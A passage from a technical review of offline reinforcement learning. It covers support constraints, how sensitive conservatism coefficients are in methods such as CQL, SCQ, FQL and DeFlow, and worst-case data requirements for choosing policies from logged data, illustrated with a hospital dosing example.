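In their 2019 paper on bootstrapping error, Kumar and colleagues argued that matching the log's distribution is stricter than necessary. The policy only has to avoid actions whose probability in the log is below the threshold ε, and it can divide its own probability among the rest in any way.

This freedom matters most when the behavior policy is poor but varied. Suppose that in another state doctors chose among ten doses at random, and one dose is worth 0.2 more than the rest. A policy that always gives the same dose has a KL divergence of 2.30, whichever dose it gives, while choosing at random has a divergence of zero. With a weight of 0.455, the best policy under the penalty gives the best dose only 15% of the time. A 5% support threshold allows all ten doses, so the policy can always choose the best one.

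A lower KL weight would help in this state but could do harm elsewhere. Raising the best dose's probability to 90% requires a weight of about 0.046. In a state where one action makes up 90% of the log and another 0.1%, that weight lets the rare action become more probable than the common one if the critic overestimates it by slightly more than 0.31. The 5% threshold still excludes the rare action. A support constraint with a single coefficient can therefore give the policy more freedom in states where the log is varied while remaining strict in states where it is not.

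The threshold gives limited protection because it applies to one decision at a time. Suppose a policy takes an action that doctors chose 10% of the time, and does so five hours in a row. If doctors chose independently each hour, only about one logged patient in 100,000 will have had the same sequence. Each decision is well within the support, but the patient's condition afterward may be unlike anything in the log. Kumar and colleagues' bound reflects this problem by getting looser as the rarest state that the allowed actions can reach becomes rarer.

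### Three ways to enforce it

Fujimoto and colleagues had already proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) in 2018. In its simplest form, it is ordinary Q-learning with the maximum taken only over actions logged in that state. They proved that this finds the best policy that stays within the log, which is at least as good as the behavior policy, if the environment is deterministic and every logged next state also has a logged action. One record of each action in a state is enough because the result is always the same. In medicine, the same treatment can have different results, so a single good outcome may be due to luck.

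Continuous states and actions rarely repeat exactly, so the practical version of BCQ trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the log. At each decision it draws n candidates from the model, adjusts each by at most Φ to increase its value, and picks the one with the highest value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it imitates the log. As n grows and Φ approaches the full range of actions, it becomes Q-learning. The number of candidates acts as a soft threshold on how rare an action can be and still be considered. With n = 10, an action with a 10% share is drawn at least once 65% of the time, and an action with a 1% share about 10% of the time. With n = 100, the 1% action is drawn 63% of the time. Kumar and colleagues classed BCQ as an implicit distribution constraint and found it too restrictive to improve much on the behavior policy.

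Their own method, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), trains the actor to maximize its estimated value while keeping the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the policy's actions and the logged actions below a threshold. MMD compares two sets of sampled actions using a kernel, which measures how similar two actions are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. A multiplier enforces the threshold, as in CQL-Lagrange.

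The MMD threshold is a distance, whereas ε in the theory is a minimum probability, and the two can rank actions differently. Suppose the similarity is 1 for identical doses, 0.5 for doses half a unit apart and 0.25 for doses a full unit apart. The squared MMD from the log is then 0.02 for always giving no drug, 1.22 for always giving the full dose and 0.87 for always giving the half dose. Any threshold that allows the full dose therefore also allows the half dose, but a support constraint should allow the full dose and exclude the half dose.

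Wu and colleagues found another problem when they ran BEAR with its recommended threshold of 0.05. The multiplier rose throughout training, which implies that the policy "almost never satisfied" the constraint. In practice, BEAR was applying a large penalty whose strength depended on how long training had run. A fixed penalty weight is simpler and did slightly better.

*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced SPOT, which penalizes the actor for choosing actions with low estimated density in the log. The coefficient is the weight of this penalty. The density represents the support more directly than MMD does, but a weighted penalty is not a hard threshold. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the density, then for a deterministic policy and a finite set of actions it equals the KL penalty, and it again outweighs the full dose's advantage at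 a weight of 0.455. The paper lists two limitations: errors in the estimated behavior policy can limit performance, and the field still needs a way to choose the weight without extensive online evaluation.

### Why an estimated density makes the threshold hard to set

A 5% threshold has a clear meaning when there are three possible doses and the shares are known. With continuous doses, the log has a density instead of shares, and its value depends on the units. Expressing a dose in units ten times as large makes its density ten times as high. For a robot with six motors, making the same change to all six motor commands multiplies the density by a million. A density threshold that works for one robot or drug therefore has no particular meaning for another.

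The shape of the density model also affects which doses a threshold allows. A single bell curve fitted to the example's log has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Its density at the half dose is 37 times its density at the full dose, although a tenth of the patients received the full dose and none received the half dose. Any threshold on this density that allows the full dose therefore also allows the half dose. A more flexible model could represent the two groups of patients separately. According to Tarasov and colleagues, SPOT uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that can learn such shapes.

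However, even a perfectly flexible model has to estimate rare actions from few records. If the log contains 20 patients similar to the current one and the true share of the full dose is 10%, there is a 39% chance that at most one of the 20 received it. The estimated share is then 5% or less, and a 5% threshold would forbid a well-established treatment. Lowering the threshold to allow for such errors would also permit actions that are truly rare. The best threshold depends on how accurate the density model is, which varies from state to state.

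Experiments have not shown a clear benefit from support matching on the standard robots. Wu, Tucker and Nachum compared MMD with KL and Wasserstein distances and found no consistent winner. They also briefly tried two divergences designed for support matching and saw no clear gain. They suggested that noise in their behavior policies had made the logged states more varied, but not the actions within a single state. They expected the distinction to matter more in problems with fewer states or only one decision. Their logs came from partly trained policies with added noise, unlike the ten random doses above, so the experiments barely test the case where the theory predicts the largest benefit. ReBRAC, which uses a plain squared penalty, later scored about 76 on the ant mazes after offline training, compared with 53 for SPOT, but it also used a different network design and discount factor, so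 this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

### Why coefficients can't be compared

The table shows how each coefficient works and whether its effect changes when all rewards are multiplied by the same number.

| Method | Coefficient | Effect of a larger value | Depends on reward scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAC | Penalty weight α | Closer to the log | Yes |
| TD3+BC | Value weight α | Further from the log | No |
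| ReBRAC | Actor penalty β₁ | Closer to the log | No |
| ReBRAC | Critic penalty β₂ | Closer to the log | Yes |
| IQL | Expectile τ | More weight on the best logged actions | No |
| IQL | Inverse temperature 1/T | Further from the log | Yes |
| BCQ | Candidates n and adjustment Φ | Further from the log | No |
| BEAR | MMD threshold | Further from the log | No |
| SPOT | Penalty weight | Closer to the log | Yes, unless values are normalized |

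Even descriptions of the same method can use opposite conventions. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) writes TD3+BC with α in front of the cloning term, so the original setting of 2.5 becomes 0.4. Copying 2.5 into this version would give the cloning term 6.25 times as much weight as Fujimoto and Gu intended.

Changing the measure of distance also changes what a coefficient means. In the three-dose example, the penalty outweighs the full dose's advantage at a weight of 0.455 with the KL divergence, but at 0.11 with the chi-squared divergence implied by CQL. Wu and colleagues searched weights from 0.1 to 10 for KL and from 3 to 300 for MMD. They warn that applying the best MMD settings to KL would have led them to conclude, wrongly, that KL was the worse choice.

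Changing the reward scale causes the same problem within one method. If the hospital measures survival in percentage points instead of as a fraction, the critical KL weight rises from 0.455 to 45.5. Kostrikov and his coauthors reduced this problem for the running robots by dividing rewards by the difference in return between the best and worst logged episodes. But the scale then depends on those two episodes. If returns range from 0 to 1,000 in one log and from 900 to 1,000 in another, the same inverse temperature is ten times as aggressive in the second. For the ant mazes, they subtracted 1 from every reward, which would also change the effect of TD3+BC's α.

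The same nominal coefficient can also have very different effects depending on how the policy is trained. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, Choi and colleagues used the same step size for two ways of training a policy from IQL's critic. The policy trained by IQL's weighted imitation kept a high return, while the one trained to maximize the critic's value with a cloning penalty failed. The programming framework can matter too. In *CORL*, a library of offline methods, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) found that settings from reference versions of IQL and CQL sometimes did much worse when they rewrote the algorithms in a different framework.

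Jackson and colleagues propose combining many of these methods into one algorithm with a shared set of hyperparameters, which makes comparisons clearer by removing differences in notation. They also define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter. The range has to stay the same across datasets, so researchers cannot quietly choose a new one for each task. But for a coefficient that depends on the reward scale, a fixed range covers the same degrees of conservatism in two datasets only if their rewards are on comparable scales.

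## Controlled sweeps of the coefficient

A sweep trains the same method on the same log with several values of the coefficient, then measures each policy's return in a simulator. The results show how much a bad setting lowers the return, and whether good settings follow a pattern that someone could apply to a new log.

Some papers report a score for every setting, while others report only the best setting for each task, which is weaker evidence because it doesn't show how quickly return falls as the coefficient moves away from that setting. If scores are nearly flat across the grid, one setting ranks first by chance, and two "best" values a hundredfold apart may be equally good.

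### Early trials with conservative Q-learning

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tried CQL's budget τ at 2, 5 and 10, and judged the results by the critic's values instead of by returns. At τ = 2, α sometimes climbed into the millions, and the critic's estimates fell as low as minus one million. At τ = 10, the estimates diverged to above one million on some of the kitchen and robotic hand logs. A budget of 5 avoided both problems on those logs, and the estimates for the running robots were stable at either 5 or 10.

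Judging τ by the critic's values catches divergence but can miss failures where the values don't diverge. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* includes a run on Walker2d's medium log with the conservative penalty removed. The critic's average estimate was 476, compared with 333 for the same method with α = 1. An estimate of 476 doesn't look like divergence, yet the policy scored −0.2, while the one trained with the penalty scored 79.4.

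The CQL paper also compares a budget of τ = 10 with a fixed α of 5. The table shows the paper's returns converted to D4RL scores.

| Log | Budget τ = 10 | Fixed α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 58.0 | 49.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 48.7 | 31.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.1 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 26.7 | 23.0 |
| Walker2d, random-expert | 91.1 | 85.7 |
| AntMaze, medium-diverse | 53 | 21 |
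| AntMaze, large-play | 15 | 2 |
| AntMaze, large-diverse | 14 | 5 |

The 48.7 for Hopper's medium-replay log comes from another table in the same paper, because the comparison table's medium-replay row repeats the return for Hopper's medium log. This looks like a copying error and would exaggerate the budget's advantage.

Fixing α at 5 reduces the return only slightly on some of the running robots, but it loses most of the return in the large mazes. However, the comparison covers only one budget and one fixed value. The budget may have done better because α adapted during training, or because 5 was a poor choice for mazes and another constant would have done as well.

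For Atari games, Kumar and colleagues set α to 4 or 1 depending on the amount of data, and to 0.5 when the data came from the first 20% of a training run. They used the same value for every game within each setting and gave no scores for other values. CQL's drop in the game Asterix, from 592 with 1% of the data to 156 with 10%, isn't good evidence that an α of 1 was too low, because REM, a competing method without this penalty, also fell, from 387 to 75, on the same two datasets.

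### The cost of too little and too much

*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) provides a clearer sweep. Its method, SCQ, resembles CQL but penalizes only actions far from the logged ones. The table shows HalfCheetah scores at both ends of the sweep and at the best α for each log. The scores at the two ends are averages over five random seeds, and the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

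| HalfCheetah log | α = 0 | Best α | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 48.3 ± 19.2 | 68.3 ± 1.6 (α = 0.05) | 46.5 ± 0.3 |
| Medium-replay | 37.5 ± 12.3 | 57.2 ± 1.8 (α = 0.2) | 43.7 ± 0.2 |
| Medium-expert | 16.6 ± 6.7 | 98.8 ± 0.6 (α = 4) | 96.8 ± 0.3 |

On the medium log, removing the penalty (α = 0) lowered the average score by 20 points compared with the best α, and setting α to 10, which is 200 times the best value, lowered it by 22. On the medium-expert log, removing the penalty lowered the score by 82 points, while setting α to 10 lowered it by only 2. Every run with α = 10 on the medium log scored close to 46.5. With α = 0, the standard deviation was 19, so a single run could easily look good or very bad by luck.

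This pattern occurs because the policy approaches the behavior policy as the conservatism coefficient grows, so its return should not fall far below what imitation would achieve. Nothing similar limits how far the return can fall when the coefficient is too small. If the people or programs that produced the log did reasonably well, a coefficient that is too large should therefore be safer than one that is too small.

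The main results of the CQL paper give a rough test on more kinds of data. CQL adds its penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), which was designed for learning by trial and error, so SAC's scores approximate CQL's at α = 0. The scores of pure imitation approximate CQL's when α is very large. These are averages over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Log | SAC (no penalty) | CQL | Imitation |
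|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.3 | 17.7 | 4.5 |
| Medium | −0.9 | 60.5 | 23.9 |
| Medium-replay | 1.0 | 40.5 | 20.5 |
| Medium-expert | 1.8 | 90.7 | 53.0 |
| Random-expert | 19.8 | 98.0 | 4.0 |
| Expert | −0.5 | 122.9 | 113.9 |

Removing the penalty makes scores collapse on four of the six kinds of log. On expert data, the score falls from nearly perfect to zero, while imitation loses only 9 points. ReBRAC's average score also collapsed without its actor penalty.

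The order reverses on the random logs. They contain a wide range of actions, so the critic extrapolates less, and they contain no behavior worth imitating. SAC nearly matches CQL there, mostly because of HalfCheetah, where SAC scores 30.5 and imitation scores 2.1. On the random-expert logs, imitation and SAC both do badly. Imitation copies a mix of good and useless behavior, and SAC overestimates actions outside the log, but CQL can use the critic to pick out the expert's actions.

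Setting the coefficient too high is safer than setting it too low only when the logged behavior is worth copying. If a hospital's doctors already treat patients well, a policy that imitates them will also do well. If the log comes from many undirected attempts, a policy that imitates it may score close to zero, in which case too high a coefficient is as bad as one that is too low.

### Whether the best value follows the data

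SCQ's best α for HalfCheetah was 80 times higher on the medium-expert log than on the medium log. A user who could predict such differences from the type of log could skip the sweep. The SCQ paper and the 2026 paper on Peng's Q(λ), whose method is called CPQL, both list their best α for the same 15 logs, so a reader can check whether the pattern repeats. The CPQL paper searched seven values of α from 0.1 to 10, together with eight values of a second coefficient, λ, that shifts the critic toward the value of the behavior policy. Its reported scores are averages over five seeds.

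| Log | HalfCheetah (SCQ / CPQL) | Hopper (SCQ / CPQL) | Walker2d (SCQ / CPQL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1 / 0.1 | 1 / 0.1 | 15 / 0.5 |
| Medium | 0.05 / 0.1 | 2.5 / 0.1 | 2 / 1 |
| Medium-replay | 0.2 / 0.1 | 1 / 0.5 | 2 / 1 |
| Medium-expert | 4 / 10 | 15 / 5 | 1.5 / 1 |
| Expert | 5 / 3 | 10 / 10 | 1 / 1 |

The medium and expert logs are both narrow but differ greatly in quality. For HalfCheetah, the best α is 100 times as large on the expert logs as on the medium logs in one paper and 30 times as large in the other. For Hopper, the factors are 4 and 100. The medium and medium-replay logs differ more in coverage, and the best α changes between them by at most a factor of five, in no consistent direction. For these two robots, quality seems to matter more than coverage, and stronger penalties seem to work better with better logs, plausibly because there is less to gain from departing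 from an expert.

Walker2d doesn't fit this pattern. SCQ's best α for it falls from 15 on random data to 1 on expert data, and CPQL's stays between 0.5 and 1. CPQL's second coefficient, λ, may be taking over α's role, as its best value on Walker2d's expert data was 0.99, almost the highest possible.

Even a reliable pattern would be hard for a hospital to use, because it knows how its patients fared on average but not how much better they could have done. In D4RL, the label "expert" provides that information. A hospital's log may look the same whether it came from a medium policy on an easy problem or an expert policy on a hard one.

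The choice of coefficient also depends on the robot, even when the logs are comparable. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets two coefficients, α and λ, for each task. Its α is 5 for all the Hopper and Walker2d logs it lists, but 0.05 for HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay logs and 0.5 for its medium-expert log. On every comparable log, the λ for HalfCheetah is also at most a tenth of the λ for the other robots. One likely reason is that the simulator ends a Hopper or Walker2d run when the robot falls, while a HalfCheetah run continues, so a bad action loses less reward.

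### Two coefficients at once

Many recent methods have more than one source of conservatism, and the best value of one depends on the other. An experiment in the CPQL paper shows this using a log of 200,000 Walker2d steps from a policy that scored 20. With α fixed at 5, the score rose from 45.9 at λ = 0, which is plain CQL, to 63.5 at λ = 0.3 and 81.3 at λ = 0.7. With λ = 0.7 but no α penalty, the score was 0.1.

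A critic can be very pessimistic without ruining the policy. In this experiment, CQL's value estimates averaged 76, while the policy that produced the log had an average value of about 193. The learned policy still scored more than twice as high as the logged one, because choosing an action depends on the order of the values, not their level.

A second coefficient can also hide the effect of the first. In the medium and large ant mazes, SCQ adds a cloning penalty to the actor. Setting α to zero while keeping that penalty lowered the score from 81.1 to 64.0 on one medium-maze log and from 79.4 to 70.9 on another. On the two large mazes, the score changed from 67.2 to 61.6 and from 60.0 to 62.6. With standard deviations of up to 33, differences of this size could be due to chance. Someone who looked only at the large mazes might conclude that conservatism hardly matters, when the cloning penalty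 had replaced the conservatism that α provided.

### Flow policies and harder tasks

Since 2025, much of the work on offline learning has moved to flow policies. A flow policy is a generative network that turns random noise into an action in small steps, so it can represent logs in which people took several distinct actions in the same situation. Researchers often test these policies on OGBench, a newer benchmark in which simulated robots navigate mazes, move cubes and solve button puzzles. Scores are usually success rates.

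*Flow Q-Learning* (2025) introduced FQL, now a standard method, which trains a policy to maximize the critic's value while staying close to a flow policy that imitates the logged data. The paper calls α, the weight on staying close, the method's most important hyperparameter. In its tests, with eight seeds per setting, α needed tuning for each environment, while the number of flow steps and the distribution of flow times used in training mattered little. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) repeated FQL's sweep on three tasks and ran a similar one for its own method. It also found that α mattered most, ahead of the method's temperature.

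*DeFlow* (2026) gives the most detailed numbers. Its method first trains a flow policy to imitate the log, then trains a second network to adjust each action that the imitator proposes. A budget δ limits the average squared size of the adjustment. This resembles a support constraint, as the policy can use any action close to one that the imitator might produce, however rarely. On a manipulation task, the scores were:

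| Budget δ | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 55 | 50 | 27 | 8 | 4 |

A fortyfold increase in δ removed almost all of the return. The strictest setting in the sweep did best, so the sweep doesn't show where strictness begins to hurt. A separate test showed that too much strictness does hurt performance. When the developers switched off the adjustments in policies they had already trained, success fell from 62% to 10% on a task with two cubes, and from 35% to 0.5% on a 3×3 button puzzle.

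These results confirm that erring toward conservatism is not always safe. Across the ten OGBench environments in the FQL paper, plain imitation succeeded between 0% and 11% of the time, because the logs contain useful movements but few complete solutions to the tasks. Imitation therefore gives an overly cautious policy almost no protection in these environments, unlike on HalfCheetah.

*DeFlow* also compares fixed penalty weights with a version that adapts the weight to meet the budget:

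| Task | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 7 | 48 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 35 | 23 |

For the cubes, moving one step in either direction from the best fixed weight loses nearly all of the score. For the puzzle, the score falls from 7 to 0 and then rises to 35, so a user could not safely guess a setting's result from its neighbors. The spacing of the weights is uncertain because the current code squares the weight, so that a nominal 3 acts as 9, and the developers could not recover the version that produced these results. Squaring does not change the order of the settings.

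The best weight also changed when training continued with new data from the simulator. For the cubes, success with a weight of 3 rose from 7% to 89%. For the puzzle, success with that weight fell from 35%, which had been the best result, to 0%, while the three smallest weights reached 100%.

The adaptive version avoids the worst failures in this table, but it needs a budget, and the first table shows how much the budget matters. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem with another adaptive method. That method adjusts α during training, but the final return still depends on α's starting value, especially on tasks with sparse rewards.

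### Whether a default works elsewhere

The simplest way to avoid trials would be to reuse a value that worked on other tasks. This can be tolerable within one robot. The lowest nonzero α that the SCQ paper tested on all three HalfCheetah logs, which was at most 1, scored 60.3, 50.7 and 92.2. These scores are 6.5 to 8 points below those of the best settings, even though the best α ranges from 0.05 to 4 across the logs. The shared α scored far better than no penalty, and better on average than α = 10.

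Defaults also carry over between tasks that share a robot and a style of data. FQL uses one α for all five tasks in each OGBench environment, where only the goal changes. Defaults carry over much less well between environments. The FQL paper searched α from 3 to 1,000 for most tasks and from 1,000 to 30,000 for the robotic hand, a 10,000-fold range overall.

Part of this range comes from differences in reward scale. Flow Q-Learning uses larger values for the hand tasks because their returns are larger, and it recommends normalizing the critic's values on new tasks. Even after normalization, it suggests starting with six values from 0.03 to 10, the largest more than 300 times the smallest.

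ReBRAC already normalizes its values in the actor's objective, so its settings show how much variation remains. *DeFlow* lists per-task coefficients for several methods, including these:

| OGBench environment | FQL's α | ReBRAC's β₁ | DeFlow's δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large | 10 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Humanoid maze, large | 30 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Ant soccer | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One cube | 300 | 1 | 0.001 |
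| Two cubes | 300 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Puzzle, 3×3 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.0005 |
| Puzzle, 4×4 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.0005 |

Higher values of α and β₁, and lower values of δ, keep the policy closer to the logged data. ReBRAC's β₁ varies by a factor of 333, which reward scale alone can't explain. The policy has to stay closer to the data in the manipulation tasks than in the navigation tasks, probably because a small movement error can cause a robot to drop a cube but rarely prevents an agent from getting through a maze.

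*DeFlow* tries to turn this into a rule. It measures how much the logged actions vary among similar states by comparing each state with its five nearest neighbors in the log. It then sets δ to roughly a tenth of this variance for fine manipulation and to about the full variance for navigation. The variance can be computed from the log without any trials, but choosing the multiplier takes knowledge of the task, and the rule has exceptions. For example, the humanoid maze is a navigation task, but its δ is as small as the one for cubes. The paper calls the variance a "rough scale heuristic" and says that nobody has validated it as a predictor of the best budget.

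A pattern found with one method may not hold for another. *QPILOTS* (2026) steers a finished flow policy toward actions that the critic scores highly, with a coefficient that sets the strength of the steering. The paper sweeps this coefficient from 0.1 to 2 with four seeds on two tasks from each OGBench domain. In most domains, performance peaked between 0.1 and 0.5 and declined gently on either side, so a default in that range would usually be adequate. But on a 4×4 puzzle with sparse rewards, the policy succeeded only at 2.0, the strongest steering tested. FQL and ReBRAC, by contrast, use some of their strictest settings for the 4×4 puzzle. The sparser rewards may explain some of the difference, but a user who inferred from FQL that puzzles need a conservative setting would have chosen a QPILOTS coefficient that fails.

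### Methods that seem less sensitive

Several papers claim that their method removes most of this sensitivity. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) swept α from 0.01 to 300 on three OGBench tasks. Success with QC-MFQL peaked sharply at a value that depended on the task. The paper's own method, LPS, and the earlier DSRL stayed stable across a wide range of α.

The comparison is uneven because neither LPS nor DSRL normally has an α. To include them, the developers multiplied the training loss of the underlying imitation policy by α. In these methods, the reward-maximizing part only selects the random input to the imitator, so the imitator's range of actions limits which actions the policy can take. Changing α therefore doesn't change the trade-off between reward and caution as it does for QC-MFQL. The flat curves show that the design fixes the degree of conservatism,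 not that every degree works equally well. Users still benefit from having one fewer number to choose.

The CPQL paper makes a similar claim, reporting that CPQL outperforms CQL on Walker2d, that its performance varies less with α, and that it does well even with small α. This is plausible, since λ already pulls the critic toward the behavior policy. But Walker2d is the robot whose best α varied least between logs, and α and λ were still tuned separately for every log.

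Outside robotics, a 2023 study of offline learning to rank, in which a program learns from logged clicks how to order search results, found that changing α made little difference. A ranking involves far fewer successive decisions than a robot's run, so overestimates may build up less.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) claim in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that their method improves on the behavior policy across a wide range of pessimism settings. This kind of robustness would give a hospital a valuable guarantee against doing worse than current practice, but a policy can improve on the behavior policy and still be far from the best available. For example, on HalfCheetah's medium log, SCQ scored 46.5 with α = 10, slightly above the 43.2 that the CPQL paper reports for imitation, but 68.3 with α = 0.05.

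## What has been proved about selecting policies from logged data

Without a simulator, a hospital would have to choose among a sweep's candidate policies using only its log. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) proved in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, selecting the best policy can take about as much data as estimating a policy's value, even though selection only requires knowing which policy is best.

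If every candidate policy's value can be estimated to within ε/2, the policy with the highest estimate has a value within ε of the best candidate's, because its estimate is at most ε/2 too high and the best candidate's is at most ε/2 too low. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. If an estimate needs data proportional to log(1/δ)/ε², where δ is the chance of failure, choosing among ten candidates with 95% confidence takes about seven times as much data as evaluating one policy to within ε, and choosing among a thousand takes about thirteen times as much.

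### Turning a selector into a value estimate

The other half shows that a method for selecting policies can also be used to estimate a policy's value. Suppose a selector takes a log and two policies and, with high probability, returns one whose value is within some tolerance of the better one's. To estimate a target policy's value, Liu and colleagues add a new first decision to the environment. One option ends the episode with a known reward r, and the other leads into the original environment, where the target policy takes over. The selector then has to choose between a policy worth r and one worth the same as the target policy.

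The log needs records of the new decision, which anyone can generate because its consequences are known. These records add no information about the original environment. If the selector returns the policy that takes the known reward r, the target policy is worth at most r plus the tolerance. If it returns the target policy, that policy is worth at least r minus the tolerance. Repeating the selection with different values of r narrows the range of possible values for the target policy.

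Suppose the target policy's true value is 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the hospital wants an estimate within 0.03 of it. The selector's tolerance must be two thirds of 0.03, or 0.02. Each query sets r to the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Query | Known reward r | Selector returns | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Target policy | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Known reward | 0.5 to 0.75 |
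| 3 | 0.625 | Known reward | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.563 | Target policy | 0.563 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.594 | Target policy | 0.594 to 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.609 | Target policy | 0.609 to 0.625 |

The search stops when the range is no wider than the tolerance, and the estimate is the midpoint, 0.617. In the third query the two options differ by only 0.005, so the selector may return either. If it had returned the target policy, the search would have continued above 0.625 and ended at 0.633, which is still within 0.03 of the true value.

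Six queries are enough here, and a tolerance of 0.001 would take only ten. For 95% confidence in the result, each of the six queries can fail at most 0.8% of the time, and meeting that limit adds little to the data needed. If a selector needed far fewer episodes than evaluation does, this procedure would evaluate policies with fewer episodes than evaluation requires, which is a contradiction.

The comparison in the proof is artificial, but a hospital can face a similar one. It can calculate the value of its current practice by averaging the outcomes in its log. To decide whether to replace that practice with a less conservative policy, it has to compare this known value with the new policy's unknown value.

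### How much data the worst case takes

Liu and colleagues combined the reduction with an earlier result on evaluation to show that, in environments with A actions and H steps, a selector needs on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes to guarantee a choice within ε of the best. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 4 actions, 11 steps and ε = 0.1 give 4^10/0.1², or about 105 million episodes, compared with about 14,000 patients in the septic shock study.

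The hard environment is a chain of states. In each state, one action leads to the next state, and every other action leads to a dead end without reward. The behavior policy's least frequent action is the one that continues the chain, so with four actions, at most a quarter of the logged episodes that reach a state get past it. The target policy always takes that action. At the end of the chain, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in one version of the environment and 0.3 in another.

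One of the 11 steps is the added choice between the chain and a known reward. If that reward is 0.4, choosing wrongly loses 0.1 in either version. Even a behavior policy that acts at random completes the other ten steps only once in 1,048,576 episodes. Telling a 50% chance from a 30% chance, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 60 observations of the final reward, or about 65 million episodes. Choosing a better behavior policy in advance doesn't help, because for every behavior policy there is a chain that requires its rarest actions.

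"Worst case" means that no selector is guaranteed to succeed in every environment with fewer episodes. A particular hospital may face a much easier problem. Liu and colleagues point out that if all candidates have the same value, a random choice is as good as any, although estimating that value may still be hard. The flat parts of a sweep come close to this, since picking the worse of two settings with nearly equal scores loses little performance. But an easier problem can still be hard, and in the same paper's Atari experiments no selection method consistently beat random choice.

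### Coverage of every candidate

The chain is hard because the log almost never contains what the target policy would do. Selection guarantees rule out such cases by assuming that the log covers the candidate policies, but methods differ in what the log must cover.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that reweighting logged episodes can give a treatment policy a guarantee like the one held-out data give an ordinary prediction. But the number of episodes needed is multiplied by C^H, where C is the largest ratio between the policy's probability of an action and the behavior policy's, and H is the number of decisions in an episode. Over 48 hourly decisions, this factor is 2.6 if C is 1.02, 97 if C is 1.1, and about 280 trillion if C is 2. Only candidates very close to the behavior policy can be evaluated this way without a large increase in episodes.

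These figures are often too pessimistic, because reweighting doesn't account for different sequences of actions leading to the same state. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does, so it needs the log to cover state-action pairs instead of whole sequences. The data needed grow in proportion to the largest ratio, across these pairs, of how often the policy would reach the state and take the action to how often the pair appears in the log.

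Suppose again that a policy repeats for five hours an action that doctors chose 10% of the time, in this case a full dose. If the drug wears off within the hour and doesn't otherwise change the patient's condition, the log contains many patients in the same state, and the ratio stays at 10. If the drug accumulates, the ratio is 100,000, because very few logged patients reached the state that follows the fifth dose. A hospital can't calculate the ratio from the policy alone, because the ratio also depends on where the policy's actions would lead.

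FQE repeatedly fits a network to the reward plus the previous version's estimate of the next state's value. Its guarantee also requires the network to be able to represent the correct answer to every one of these fitting problems, a condition called Bellman completeness. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 proof that FQE can diverge even when the network can represent the policy's true Q-function, the data is unlimited and the model has a single parameter. Making the network larger can make the condition harder to meet, because each function it adds creates another target that it has to represent.

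### Why pessimism helps training more than selection

Pessimistic training methods need less coverage. If a method maximizes a valid lower bound on each policy's value, the policy it returns is nearly as good as any policy that the log covers well. Choosing the candidate with the highest FQE estimate has no such guarantee, because a single poorly covered candidate with an inflated estimate can rank first.

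The same idea could apply to selection by choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound, but the margins of error depend on the coverage ratios, which the hospital in the five-policy example doesn't know. In that example, policy A had an estimated return of 0.95 and policy C one of 0.80. If the hospital knew that the margins were 0.5 for A and 0.05 for C, it would calculate lower bounds of 0.45 and 0.75 and rightly choose C.

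Jiang and Xie describe a method that doesn't require knowing the ratio. For each policy, it takes the lowest value given by any Q-function that fits the log to within a tolerance. This produces a valid lower bound, but the user has to choose a class of Q-functions and a tolerance. A more practical version replaces the tolerance with another conservatism coefficient, a weight on the Bellman error.

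### What Bellman-error selection assumes

Another approach compares the candidates' critics instead of estimating their policies' returns. An optimal policy's Q-function has no Bellman error, so a selector can choose the critic with the smallest error and use the policy that follows it. Liu and colleagues show that this needs stronger assumptions than FQE. The log has to cover an optimal policy as well as every candidate, and at least one candidate's critic has to be nearly correct.

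Under these assumptions, the chosen policy's shortfall from the optimal policy is at most

2H · √(C · (ε_sub + ε_est))

Here C is the largest coverage ratio, ε_sub is the smallest average squared Bellman error among the candidates, and ε_est is the error in estimating it. More data reduce ε_est but not ε_sub. With 11 steps, C = 10 and a typical Bellman error of 0.01 for the best critic, the bound allows a loss of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with unlimited data.

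Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a critic equal to 100 times the optimal Q-function. Multiplying every value by 100 doesn't change which action has the highest value, so the critic's policy is optimal. But without discounting, the critic's Bellman error at each step is 99 times the expected reward. Selecting by Bellman error would therefore reject it in favor of the optimal Q-function plus a little random noise, whose policy may be worse wherever the noise exceeds the difference between two actions' values. Collecting more data would only make this choice more certain. Adding the optimal Q-function to the candidates would solve the problem, but it is unknown.

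### Where little conservatism causes trouble

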